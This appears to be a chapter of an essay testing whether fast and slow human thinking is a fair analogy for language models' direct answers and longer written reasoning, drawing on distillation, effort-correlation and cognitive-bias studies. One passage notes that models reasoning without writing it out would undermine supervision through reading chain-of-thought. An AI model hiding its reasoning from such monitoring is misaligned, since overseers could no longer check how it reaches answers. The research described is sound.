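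Suppose a rail strike begins on the morning of someone's flight. They could search by comparing the remaining routes to the airport one at a time. They could apply an explicit rule, such as "no route may include a train", to a list of timetables. They could reason about causes and work out that the strike will also fill the buses, even if they have never seen a strike before. They could also write down any of this reasoning before deciding, or write a page that includes none of it. A system might do one of these things well and the others badly.

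So the success of longer written reasoning in mathematics doesn't show that networks have acquired the System 2 that Bengio described in 2021. By the 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio was using the term for explanations, arguments and proofs generated at run time. The two uses are related, because a good explanation recombines pieces of knowledge, but a model could write very long explanations and still be wrong whenever circumstances changed.

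### The argument in three premises

Bengio and colleagues don't set out their comparison as a formal argument, but we can reconstruct it like this:

1. In people, slow deliberation can correct the errors of fast intuition.
2. A forward pass resembles System 1.
3. Added run-time reasoning resembles System 2 in the respects that do the correcting.

So added reasoning will correct a network's errors.

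The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. Psychologists on both sides of the dispute accept that deliberation sometimes corrects a wrong intuition and sometimes rationalizes it. Even a perfect analogy would therefore show only that added reasoning *can* correct a network's errors.

For the argument to work, a forward pass must also make the kinds of mistake that people make when they answer intuitively and that further thought can fix. Being fast, automatic and effortless isn't enough. A bathroom scale is all three, but if it reads two kilograms too high, averaging ten weighings won't correct the error.

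The conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to human psychology. To find the square root of 2, a program can start with a guess x and repeatedly replace it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, it gets 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142, which is right to four decimal places. Each repetition uses more computation to correct the remaining error. Written reasoning can help a network for similarly mechanical reasons, because it gives the network more steps in sequence and lets it connect facts that never appeared together in training.

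Mathematics and programming also have direct experimental evidence, so the analogy isn't needed there. It would be most useful where the benefit is hard to measure, such as in judging whether an action will cause harm. Anyone who used the analogy for those questions would have to rely on its premises.

### What Kahneman thought was missing

In a 2020 interview (*Daniel Kahneman*, Lex Fridman Podcast), Kahneman said deep learning was "more like a system one product" than a System 2 product, because it matches patterns and anticipates what will happen next. He said it couldn't reason and, more importantly, had no grasp of causality and no way to represent meaning. He gave the example of translation programs, which he said did a very good job without understanding the text. He thought a machine would need something like perception to connect its words to the world.

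You would expect a System 1 without a System 2 to lack reasoning but still have causality and meaning, because Kahneman thought that human System 1 has both. In his account, it includes a model of the world that lets people anticipate what will happen. He repeated the point at a public debate in December 2020, saying that human System 1 includes much more than the AI version, according to a viewer's report, *Thoughts on AI Debate 2*. Booch and colleagues agreed, writing that human intuition uses basic notions of cause and common sense, and that machine learning didn't seem to have either.

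This difference weakens the argument because deliberation depends on intuition. Someone deciding whether to pour boiling water into a cold glass can think it through only because they already have some sense of how glass behaves. Booch and colleagues similarly observe that, in large problems, System 2 relies on System 1 to suggest promising possibilities rather than examining every one. A network whose quick judgments ignored causes would have a poor basis for its written reasoning.

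Some of these criticisms are out of date. Reasoning models can clearly reason, at least in mathematics and programming. Kahneman also mentioned the psychologist Gary Marcus's objection that children need only two or three examples to learn something, while machines seemed to need a million. Language models can now learn many new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, but only after training on far more text than any child hears.

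It is harder to say whether a forward pass now grasps causes. Models answer many questions about causes correctly, but their training text also contains many explanations of causes. Goyal and Bengio's two equations suggest a better test, which is to change the circumstances and see whether the model's answers are still right. A model that has learned only the equivalent of "the economy grows 5 per cent a year" should fail this test.

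Kahneman also objected when the interviewer called System 1 instinctive, because it contains learned skills such as driving and speaking. When a very good chess player looks at a board, all the moves that come to mind are strong, and the player hasn't consciously rejected weak ones. When Kahneman spoke, he had some idea of what he wanted to say, and the words came out without his deliberately choosing each one. If he is right, producing language one word at a time isn't in itself a sign of System 2, which weakens part of Roitman's reason for putting language models in System 2.

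### What networks do without written reasoning

If a forward pass is like System 1, we might expect it to fail at tasks that people can do only by deliberating. The Hex program is an early counterexample. The search that Anthony and colleagues used for training simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. They trained the network on 100,000 positions from this search, then on three more batches of the same size. Playing without lookahead, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search, or about 54 per cent. That is too close to half to show that the network was better, but one pass through it was roughly as good as 10,000 simulations.

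For language models, researchers can use human working time as a common scale. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) asked models to solve easy mathematics problems immediately, without any chain of thought. He estimated each model's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes on problems that the model solves half the time. For example, a model that solved 80 per cent of one-minute problems and 20 per cent of nine-minute problems would have a horizon of three minutes on the usual curve, which treats each doubling of time as an equal step.

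Greenblatt didn't time people on these problems, but asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each one would take a typical participant in the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. The estimates seemed roughly reasonable to him, but errors in them would shift the horizon. The time a person needs is also an imperfect guide to how hard a problem is for a network. A person may spend most of a minute on multiplication that a network does almost at once, or a few seconds on a picture that the network can't interpret. Still, a horizon of even one minute would mean that a model's direct answers include work that most people would call deliberate.

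This ability seems to come largely from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied it at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* because they want to supervise models by reading their written reasoning, which doesn't work if a model can reason without writing it out. They found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought. Some changes to a network's architecture help too, and looping may be one of them.

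Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. You take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. This average is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the negative logarithms would be about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average about 1.39. The perplexity is e raised to that average, or 4, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

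Each of those probabilities comes from one forward pass. Perplexity therefore measures almost exactly what Kahneman thought deep learning was good at, anticipating what comes next. But the text includes textbook solutions, court judgments and proofs, which people wrote after long deliberation. A network that gets better at predicting the last line of a solution may have learned to do some of the reasoning behind it. Prediction can therefore teach a network to produce some of the results of human System 2 thinking in a single pass.

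Raschka reproduces OpenAI's measurements of log-perplexity for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which show that pretraining is still improving. He stresses that log-perplexity measures prediction, not success at tasks, although it still tracks how good models seem in practice. If the link Wang and colleagues found continues to hold, later models will be able to do more in their direct answers.

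### Is a forward pass System 1 by definition?

A forward pass runs by itself once it starts, as Evans and Stanovich require of a System 1 process. Any other computer program does too, including one that searches 10,000 Hex continuations or checks a proof in Lean, so we can't use this feature to identify which programs resemble intuition.

Their other requirement, that the process doesn't need working memory, separates programs better, though not cleanly. A network that answers 17 × 24 directly can't write down the intermediate result 340, but an early layer could compute it and a later layer could use it. It's unclear whether this counts as working memory, because the definition was written for people. Either way, a single pass is clearly more limited than a person thinking quietly, who can take extra steps when a calculation gets longer.

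Comparing errors is more useful for the argument, and the errors are sometimes similar. Opinions and irrelevant details influence both people's judgments and those of language models. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) quotes the System 2 Attention paper's comparison of the transformer's attention mechanism to the automatic operations of System 1. It also reports that when prompts contained opinions or irrelevant information, rewriting them improved answers to factual questions and mathematical word problems, as well as long written answers. In these cases, a quick answer was wrong for a reason that seems familiar from human psychology, and an extra step helped correct it.

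The model, however, wrote its final answer from the cleaned-up text, without the distracting material in front of it. A person who has heard a misleading opinion can't remove it from memory before deciding. A model that reasons for longer under the original prompt can't remove the distraction either, and Claude Opus 4 did worse on the question about an apple and an orange when it reasoned for longer. So the two kinds of error may look alike even though different kinds of deliberation correct them.

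### Training deliberate answers into direct ones

Yu and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to give its deliberate answers without deliberating. They used Llama-2-70B-chat, an open language model from 2023. The model first answered a large set of questions using a System 2 method, with each question asked several times or in slightly different versions. The researchers discarded the questions it answered inconsistently, then trained the same model to give the remaining answers without the intermediate text. The training data did not indicate which answers were correct.

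Two of the tasks used a method in which the model first rephrases the question. In one, the model had to join the last letters of words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". In the other, it had to say which way up a coin was after several people had each either flipped it or left it alone. In a third task, the model judged which of two answers was better. Its slow method was to list criteria, score each answer on every criterion and combine the scores. The table gives the share of correct answers for the first two tasks, and agreement with human experts on questions about writing for the third.

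| Task | Direct answer | With intermediate text | Direct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining last letters | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking a coin | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Judging answers about writing | 49.0% | 63.1% | 70.8% |

After training, the judge needed only four tokens to give a verdict. In all eight subject areas tested, from role play to mathematics, it agreed with the experts more often than the slow method did.

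After training, the model joined letters far more accurately than the method that generated its training answers. It could do so because it trained on the majority answers from eight attempts. Without the consistency filter, its accuracy was 87.5 per cent. When the researchers instead trained the model on its own *direct* answers, filtered in the same way, it reached 69.5 per cent. So more than half of the improvement from 30 to 98 per cent required no rephrasing. The model seems to have been capable of the task already and to have needed training on it.

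The coin problem has the same structure as the two-cup puzzle, and a single pass has enough layers to handle a short list of flips. Part of the model's trouble was with the wording, because direct accuracy rose from 56 to 67 per cent, without any training or intermediate reasoning, when the prompt explained that "flip" means "reverse" and asked for a yes or no.

School mathematics problems were the exception. The researchers had the model answer 7,461 of them with written reasoning, ten times each, and trained it on the majority answers. Its direct answers remained poor, possibly because these problems need more steps in sequence than the model could fit into a single pass. But only 57 per cent of the majority answers were correct, so the model also learned from many wrong ones, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Yu and colleagues mention another method that removes the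 written steps gradually during training. It produced much better direct answers than training without the steps from the start, but still not as good as answers with the steps written out.

Training of this kind saves time but removes the explanation. The judge that used to list its criteria now returns only a verdict, so someone who disagrees with it has no reasoning to examine. Scientist AI is supposed to explain its probabilities, so its developers would have to decide which answers are worth training it to give directly, without deliberation.

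### Practice and the moving boundary

Defenders of the analogy can reply that people do the same thing, since practice turns deliberate reasoning into intuition. A chess master sees at a glance what a beginner might find after ten minutes of analysis. If tasks move from System 2 to System 1 in people, we should expect them to move in networks too.

This is a good reply to the objection that a forward pass can do things that people need to deliberate about, because System 1 isn't limited to a fixed set of easy tasks. The tasks that don't become automatic are also similar. Booch and colleagues give the example of complicated arithmetic, which most people never learn to do automatically however often they do it, and Yu and colleagues' training failed on school mathematics.

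The Hex program fits the reply particularly well. Once the network had learned to play about as well as the search, Anthony and colleagues used it to guide a new search, which won 97 per cent of its games against the original. Consulting the network halved the search's speed, but this mattered little, since the original search won only 56 per cent of games against itself when it had twice as many simulations. Better intuition had made deliberation more valuable, as it does for chess players, who use their trained intuition to decide which moves to analyse.

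Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues observed a similar shift in a program that had to cross a grid while avoiding penalties. It had a fast solver, which chose moves from a record of past results, and a slow solver, which weighed the options over several steps. A third component decided which to use. The program relied mostly on the slow solver at first and switched to the fast one as it gained experience, unless the fast solver's moves were too random to be useful. With the best version of the fast solver, the program took about 70 milliseconds per route, compared with 236 for the slow solver alone, and incurred smaller penalties. But the researchers had designed the third component to make such switches, and neither solver was a language model. The experiment therefore shows that the human pattern can be useful in a machine, but not that language models follow it.

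A driver's automatic skill comes from their own practice, with immediate feedback on mistakes. Language models mostly acquire their direct abilities in pretraining, by learning to predict what other people wrote, whether it was right or wrong. A model may never itself have deliberated about the subject. Its quick answers can therefore include both expert conclusions and common misconceptions, and it may be equally fluent in both. The Hex network and Yu and colleagues' model are closer to the driver, since each learned from its own slower answers.

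Another problem with the reply is that if anything a network does without writing counts as System 1, however difficult it is, then a forward pass resembles System 1 by definition. The argument depends on whether further reasoning could correct the network's mistakes, and we can't learn that from a definition. Further reasoning can correct some of them. When the model misunderstood what "flip" meant, rephrasing the question helped. Other mistakes may come from a misconception that is common in the training text, and the model could repeat it at every step of its written reasoning.

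The boundary also moves each time a developer trains a new model. Rephrasing raised Llama's accuracy on the coin problem by 21 percentage points before training, but after training its direct answers were almost as good as those it gave with rephrasing. Other measured benefits of written reasoning may also shrink as pretraining improves, while longer reasoning may become useful on harder problems that earlier models couldn't solve. The comparison with System 1 doesn't predict which problems those will be, so developers have to measure the benefit again for every new model.

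## Whether longer reasoning is like System 2

The argument from analogy also needs its third premise, that added run-time reasoning resembles human deliberation in the ways that correct errors. The extra time alone is weak evidence of this, because copying out the question ten times would also take longer than answering quickly. Researchers have looked for stronger evidence by testing whether models reason longest on the problems that people find hard, and whether their biases shrink as they reason for longer.

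### Effort on the same problems

In a 2025 study by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT, people and reasoning models solved the same problems, of seven kinds. The researchers timed the people but counted the models' reasoning tokens, because a model's speed depends largely on its hardware, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. For both, arithmetic took the least effort and puzzles that involve working out how one coloured grid turns into another took the most.

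*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the study's correlations between human time and reasoning tokens for DeepSeek-R1. A correlation is 1 if two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Among problems of the same kind, the correlation averaged 0.57. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, which here is about a third. Between the seven kinds of problem, the correlation was 0.97. This is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on only seven points, ranging from simple sums to difficult visual puzzles, and almost any measure of work would put those in a similar order.

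A model might learn that certain forms of logic problem are hard and write more whenever it sees one. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, therefore used problems without such visible signs of difficulty. In each problem, the solver reads the beginning and end of a short story and chooses which of two explanations connects them better. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, rather than that Alec jumped up in front of everyone. Each of the 120 participants answered 40 of the 160 problems. Longer problems took them longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of problem length statistically. Human response times still correlated with the length of the models' reasoning, with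 correlations from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models.

DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when the prompt told it to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.33, but with 160 problems that difference could be due to chance. Training a model to reason may make its effort more like a person's, but this experiment doesn't establish that. People and models also found the same problems difficult. Participants were right 82.5 per cent of the time on the problems that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but 47.8 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, on those it got wrong.

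The correspondence extends to questions without a correct answer. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of made-up social media posts and, for each pair, chose the post more likely to break a hate-speech policy. The choice is easy if one post contains a racist slur and the other nothing offensive, and harder if both contain the same slur. People took 31 per cent longer over pairs in which both posts contained the same slur than over other pairs. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs, and their reasoning was 51 to 306 per cent longer when the slurs matched.

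For single decisions, the correlation between human time and reasoning length was only 0.15 to 0.19. One person's time on one pair also depends on reading speed, distraction and how seriously they take the survey. When Davidson averaged over all the pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging over random groups of the same size produced no such rise. So reasoning length predicts which kinds of decision people find hard much better than it predicts how long a particular person will take over a particular pair.

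In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) found much less. In one experiment, Italian speakers saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, "enfi" or "mavinchi", seemed closer to it in meaning. In the other, they matched an invented word with one of two real ones. The researchers compared response times with the number of reasoning tokens used by DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, using two prompts for each experiment. Only one of the eight resulting correlations, 0.28 for o4-mini, was statistically distinguishable from zero. If there were no real relationship and the tests were independent, at least one of eight would still reach significance by chance about a third of the time. In the second experiment, o4-mini used more reasoning tokens on items on which people disagreed, but DeepSeek-R1 showed no link of any kind.

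With only 50 items per experiment, the researchers would have missed a true correlation of 0.2 about 70 per cent of the time. The task was also unusual because people had to choose by intuition. When both options were invented words, neither reasoning model reliably matched people's choices more often than chance. A model without a useful method for a problem may not reason for longer on the difficult cases.

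### What the extra tokens achieve

The psychologist Marin Dujmović objected to the MIT study on the grounds that similar behaviour doesn't establish a similar mechanism. In his analogy, a bird and a car both take longer over longer journeys, but they move by different means. De Varda and colleagues accept this and claim only that people and models adapt their effort to the problem in similar ways.

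Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues raise a more damaging objection to the argument from analogy in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026). They varied how long OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reasoned and in one condition removed its reasoning entirely. Accuracy hardly changed in five of six kinds of problem from the MIT study. The model's reasoning could therefore follow the human pattern of difficulty without improving its accuracy much. They suspect that models learned this pattern from training data in which harder problems came with longer worked solutions.

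The problems may have been too easy for the model. If nearly all its direct answers are correct, longer reasoning has almost no errors to fix. Arthur found that more effort did improve accuracy on the hardest third of the story problems.

Some evidence also suggests that models do more than copy the length of worked solutions. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to imitate other models' reasoning text. The original models' reasoning lengths had an average correlation of 0.64 with human response times, compared with 0.34 for the imitators. If copying were enough to produce this resemblance to humans, the imitators should have kept more of it. The original models had learned partly through rewards for correct answers, which may have taught them when longer reasoning was worthwhile.

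Hu and Wang tested two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort. The correlation with human times was almost the same at all three settings. This is only weak evidence about the effect of additional reasoning, because in arithmetic the setting barely changed how much the models wrote. Comparing easier and harder sums was more useful. The harder sums, such as those with a digit to carry or with three numbers instead of two, got longer reasoning in 47 of 48 comparisons. Vankov and colleagues had found reasoning of about the same length for one-digit and two-digit sums, but they looked at only 12 problems.

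Hu and Wang conclude that a model learns during training how much to write for each kind of problem, and that the effort setting mostly limits the total. That would explain why models spend longer on the same kinds of problems that people do, but it doesn't show that the extra work corrects anything.

### Six biases and more time to think

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested the correction of errors more directly. If written reasoning works like deliberation in the classic account, biases that come from quick judgment should shrink as a model reasons for longer. The test used 30 short descriptions of management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each description has two versions, and one of them adds something that shouldn't affect the decision, such as an irrelevant number. The model picks an option on a scale, and the bias score is

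s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1),

where μ_C is the average choice in the plain version, μ_T is the average in the altered version, and n is the number of options. The factor k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction typical of people. For example, if an irrelevant high number moves the average from option 5 to option 6.6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 1.6 / 10 = 0.16.

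Kraishan tested seven models from four families. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 ran with reasoning on and off. DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning Qwen3 model can't turn their reasoning off, so Kraishan compared them with DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model that answers directly. The reasoning models had token limits of up to 8,192, and every model answered each version ten times, for a total of 12,350 calls.

The limits were a poor guide to how much the models reasoned. Claude averaged 437 tokens with a limit of 1,024 and only 620 with a limit of 8,192. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 tokens whatever the limit, because the service relaying the requests converted each limit into an effort level. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often ignored the limit, and 79 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's responses exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used.

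No model's bias reliably fell as it reasoned for longer. The reasoning models were also no less biased on average than their counterparts. Ignoring direction, their scores were 0.031 higher, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.010 to +0.074. Most of the counterparts scored roughly 0.25, so even the lower end of the interval would be a small reduction. If these 30 descriptions are typical, a large overall reduction in bias is therefore unlikely.

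| Bias | Influence on people | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it | +0.16 | +0.11 to +0.22 |
| Framing | Describing the same outcomes as gains or losses changes the choice | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than gains of the same size | −0.59 | −0.91 to +0.03 |
| Confirmation | Evidence for an existing belief gets too much weight | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
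| Escalation of commitment | Past investment makes people continue a failing project | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
| Availability | Events that come easily to mind seem more common | −0.04 | −0.07 to +0.01 |

Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction, and it appeared in all seven models. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation went in the opposite direction in all seven. Only the results for anchoring and framing remained reliable under a stricter test that accounted for having just five descriptions per bias.

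A negative score still means that a supposedly irrelevant detail changed the answer. Kraishan suggests that the result for loss aversion is what you would expect from someone who cares only about the average payoff. In that case, the models may have been choosing sensibly, and longer reasoning had nothing to correct. Anchoring is the best test of the analogy, because the models showed the human bias and more reasoning might have removed it. It didn't, but this result is based on only five descriptions.

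None of the models averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any description, so we can't conclude from the study what much longer reasoning would do. The comparisons for DeepSeek and Qwen also involve different networks, so they don't isolate the effect of reasoning. The cleanest evidence comes from Claude, because the same network was used with reasoning that ranged from none to about 800 tokens, and the size of its bias didn't reliably change.

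Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the description before answering. Anchoring fell on all five descriptions, but the average reduction was only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and could have been due to chance. If the reduction is real, what a model attends to may matter more than how long it reasons.

### Where longer reasoning helped, and where it did harm

Longer reasoning had a clearer benefit in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but not the options, for instance by selecting one in advance. More reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to nudges, though not immune. When one option was already selected, GPT-5's estimated cost rose nearly thirtyfold from minimal to low reasoning effort and more than a hundredfold from minimal to medium, but this made it only about as resistant to the nudge as humans.

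The two results don't necessarily conflict. Kraishan tested mostly smaller or older models, while the benefit against nudges appeared in the strongest models. The tasks also differ, because a model that notices a preselected option can compare it with the others, whereas a model asked for an estimate may have little to go on apart from the anchor. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much with a preselected option as without one, perhaps because it used the extra reasoning to evaluate the nudge.

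Models also don't make some of the human errors that reasoning could correct. Suppose the grass is wet and you learn that the sprinkler was on. Rain should now seem less likely, because the sprinkler already explains the wet grass, but people typically lower their estimate too little. Most of the models in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* did not make this error. They reasoned more strictly by rule, while people seemed to allow for causes that the question hadn't mentioned. Written reasoning made many of the models more resistant to irrelevant text in the prompt, as the analogy would predict. However, it made Claude Opus 4 less resistant on the question about an apple and an orange.

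Biases can also come and go without any change in run-time reasoning. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) describes intuitive errors that appeared as OpenAI's early models grew and then disappeared in ChatGPT. ChatGPT predates the first reasoning models, so developers can remove a human-like bias without training a model to deliberate at length.

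Deliberation can make both people and models worse at a task. In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues tested models on tasks where deliberation makes people worse, and found that written reasoning made the models worse on some of them too. One was face recognition, where describing a face in words can interfere with picking it out later. On other tasks of this kind, the models did not get worse. These shared failures make written reasoning look more like human deliberation, but they are no reason to expect better answers from it.

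### Memory, effort and a single network

A language model's counterpart to people's small working memory is its context window, the text it can take into account. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* points out that this gives a model access to all the statements and the question at the same time. When people could also see the statements and question together, they still did worse on these puzzles than o1-mini and GPT-5, but better than several earlier models.

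This difference makes "System 2" a less accurate label, but it could help a model correct errors, because the model can reread intermediate results that a person might forget. The drawback is that false steps and irrelevant numbers also remain in the model's context.

People also find deliberation tiring and often avoid it. When a model reasons for longer, it uses more computing time, so the user pays more and waits longer. *Exstill* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent when its effort setting went from 25 to 100, and that it wrote about 2.5 times as much. If people make mistakes mainly because they avoid effort, a machine that always makes the effort should correct more of these mistakes than people do. But Meyer and Frederick found that urging people to reconsider the bat-and-ball problem helped few of them,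 so avoiding effort can't fully explain human mistakes.

In two-system theories, people think using two kinds of process. A reasoning model uses the same network to generate its reasoning and its answer, and that network can also answer directly. The two modes therefore differ only in how many tokens come between the question and the answer. This resembles the view of psychologists who see intuition and deliberation as ends of a single scale. But some products combine two networks. GPT-5, for example, sends each request to a fast model or a reasoning model, depending on how complex the request seems and which tools it needs.

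In Davidson's experiment, the reasoning lengths of five of the six models seemed to fall into two clusters, one short and one long, while human response times formed a single cluster, so the models looked more like two systems than the people did. But as Davidson notes, all the models did some reasoning on every pair, and a single process would also produce two clusters if given a mixture of easy and hard cases.

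A model with a single network can still correct itself, as the example of the French capital's climate shows. It may repeat a misconception throughout its reasoning, but so may a person who believes something false. This difference is therefore a stronger objection to the label than to the inference.

The trigger for deliberation matters more for the inference. De Neys thinks people deliberate when two intuitions of similar strength compete. A user normally chooses an effort setting before the model has seen the question, so the setting can't respond to a conflict that the question creates, but the model's trained habits can. In Davidson's experiment, Grok 4 wrote more than ten times as much when choosing between a racist and a homophobic post as when choosing between a racist post and one without a slur, while people took 26 per cent longer over the first choice. De Neys' formula would also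 predict more deliberation over that choice, since there is a strong case for either post being the worse one.

A model that responds to conflict in this way may still stop early when it has one strong, wrong answer. Claude used less than a tenth of the largest limit that Kraishan set, so lack of time isn't why it kept its biases. People have the same weakness in De Neys' model, so the analogy may be accurate here, but it doesn't show that a longer limit will correct the error. A developer who wants deliberation to catch confident mistakes would need another way to trigger it, such as requiring it whenever the possible harm is large.

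### Defending or replacing the label

Alexi Gladstone and colleagues, who introduced Energy-Based Transformers in 2025, defend "System 2 Thinking" as an umbrella term that covers their method, chains of thought and tree search. Their networks score how well a candidate answer fits the input and then improve it in repeated small steps, which need not involve any written reasoning. The term is useful for naming a field of research, as long as nobody treats evidence about one method as evidence about all of them. For example, the success of tree search in Hex is very weak evidence about whether written reasoning will remove an anchor's effect.

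Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues object even to calling the text "thinking" and prefer "intermediate token generation", a term discussed in TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM 'reasoning'* (2025). A model may write "hmm" or "aha" where a person would, but not necessarily for the same purpose. Ding and colleagues' experiment with such words supports this for one small model. The objection is strongest against reading the text as a record of how the model reached its answer. The text can still be useful, because a written intermediate result can help even if the sentence around it is misleading.

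MIT News reports that the models' reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. De Varda infers that the real computation probably happens in an abstract form inside the network. He sees this as another similarity to people, who in his view don't use language to think. If he is right, the written reasoning is poor evidence of how the models' thinking resembles or differs from ours.

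Another option is to drop the psychological terms and contrast amortised inference with search, which tries out possible answers to the current question. This contrast is useful because it suggests that more time will help only if the system can both produce a better answer and recognise it as better. In an anchoring problem, the system may have no way to tell which estimate is better, so longer reasoning can leave the anchor's influence intact.

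Written reasoning doesn't clearly match either System 1 or System 2. A model may follow one line of argument to the end without trying any alternative, which is hardly a search. If Hu and Wang are right, the way it uses its tokens is a habit from training. They compare it to the skill of an expert, who reasons in much the same way when given more time. Long reasoning could then resemble System 2 because it proceeds in steps, and System 1 because practice determines which steps the model takes.
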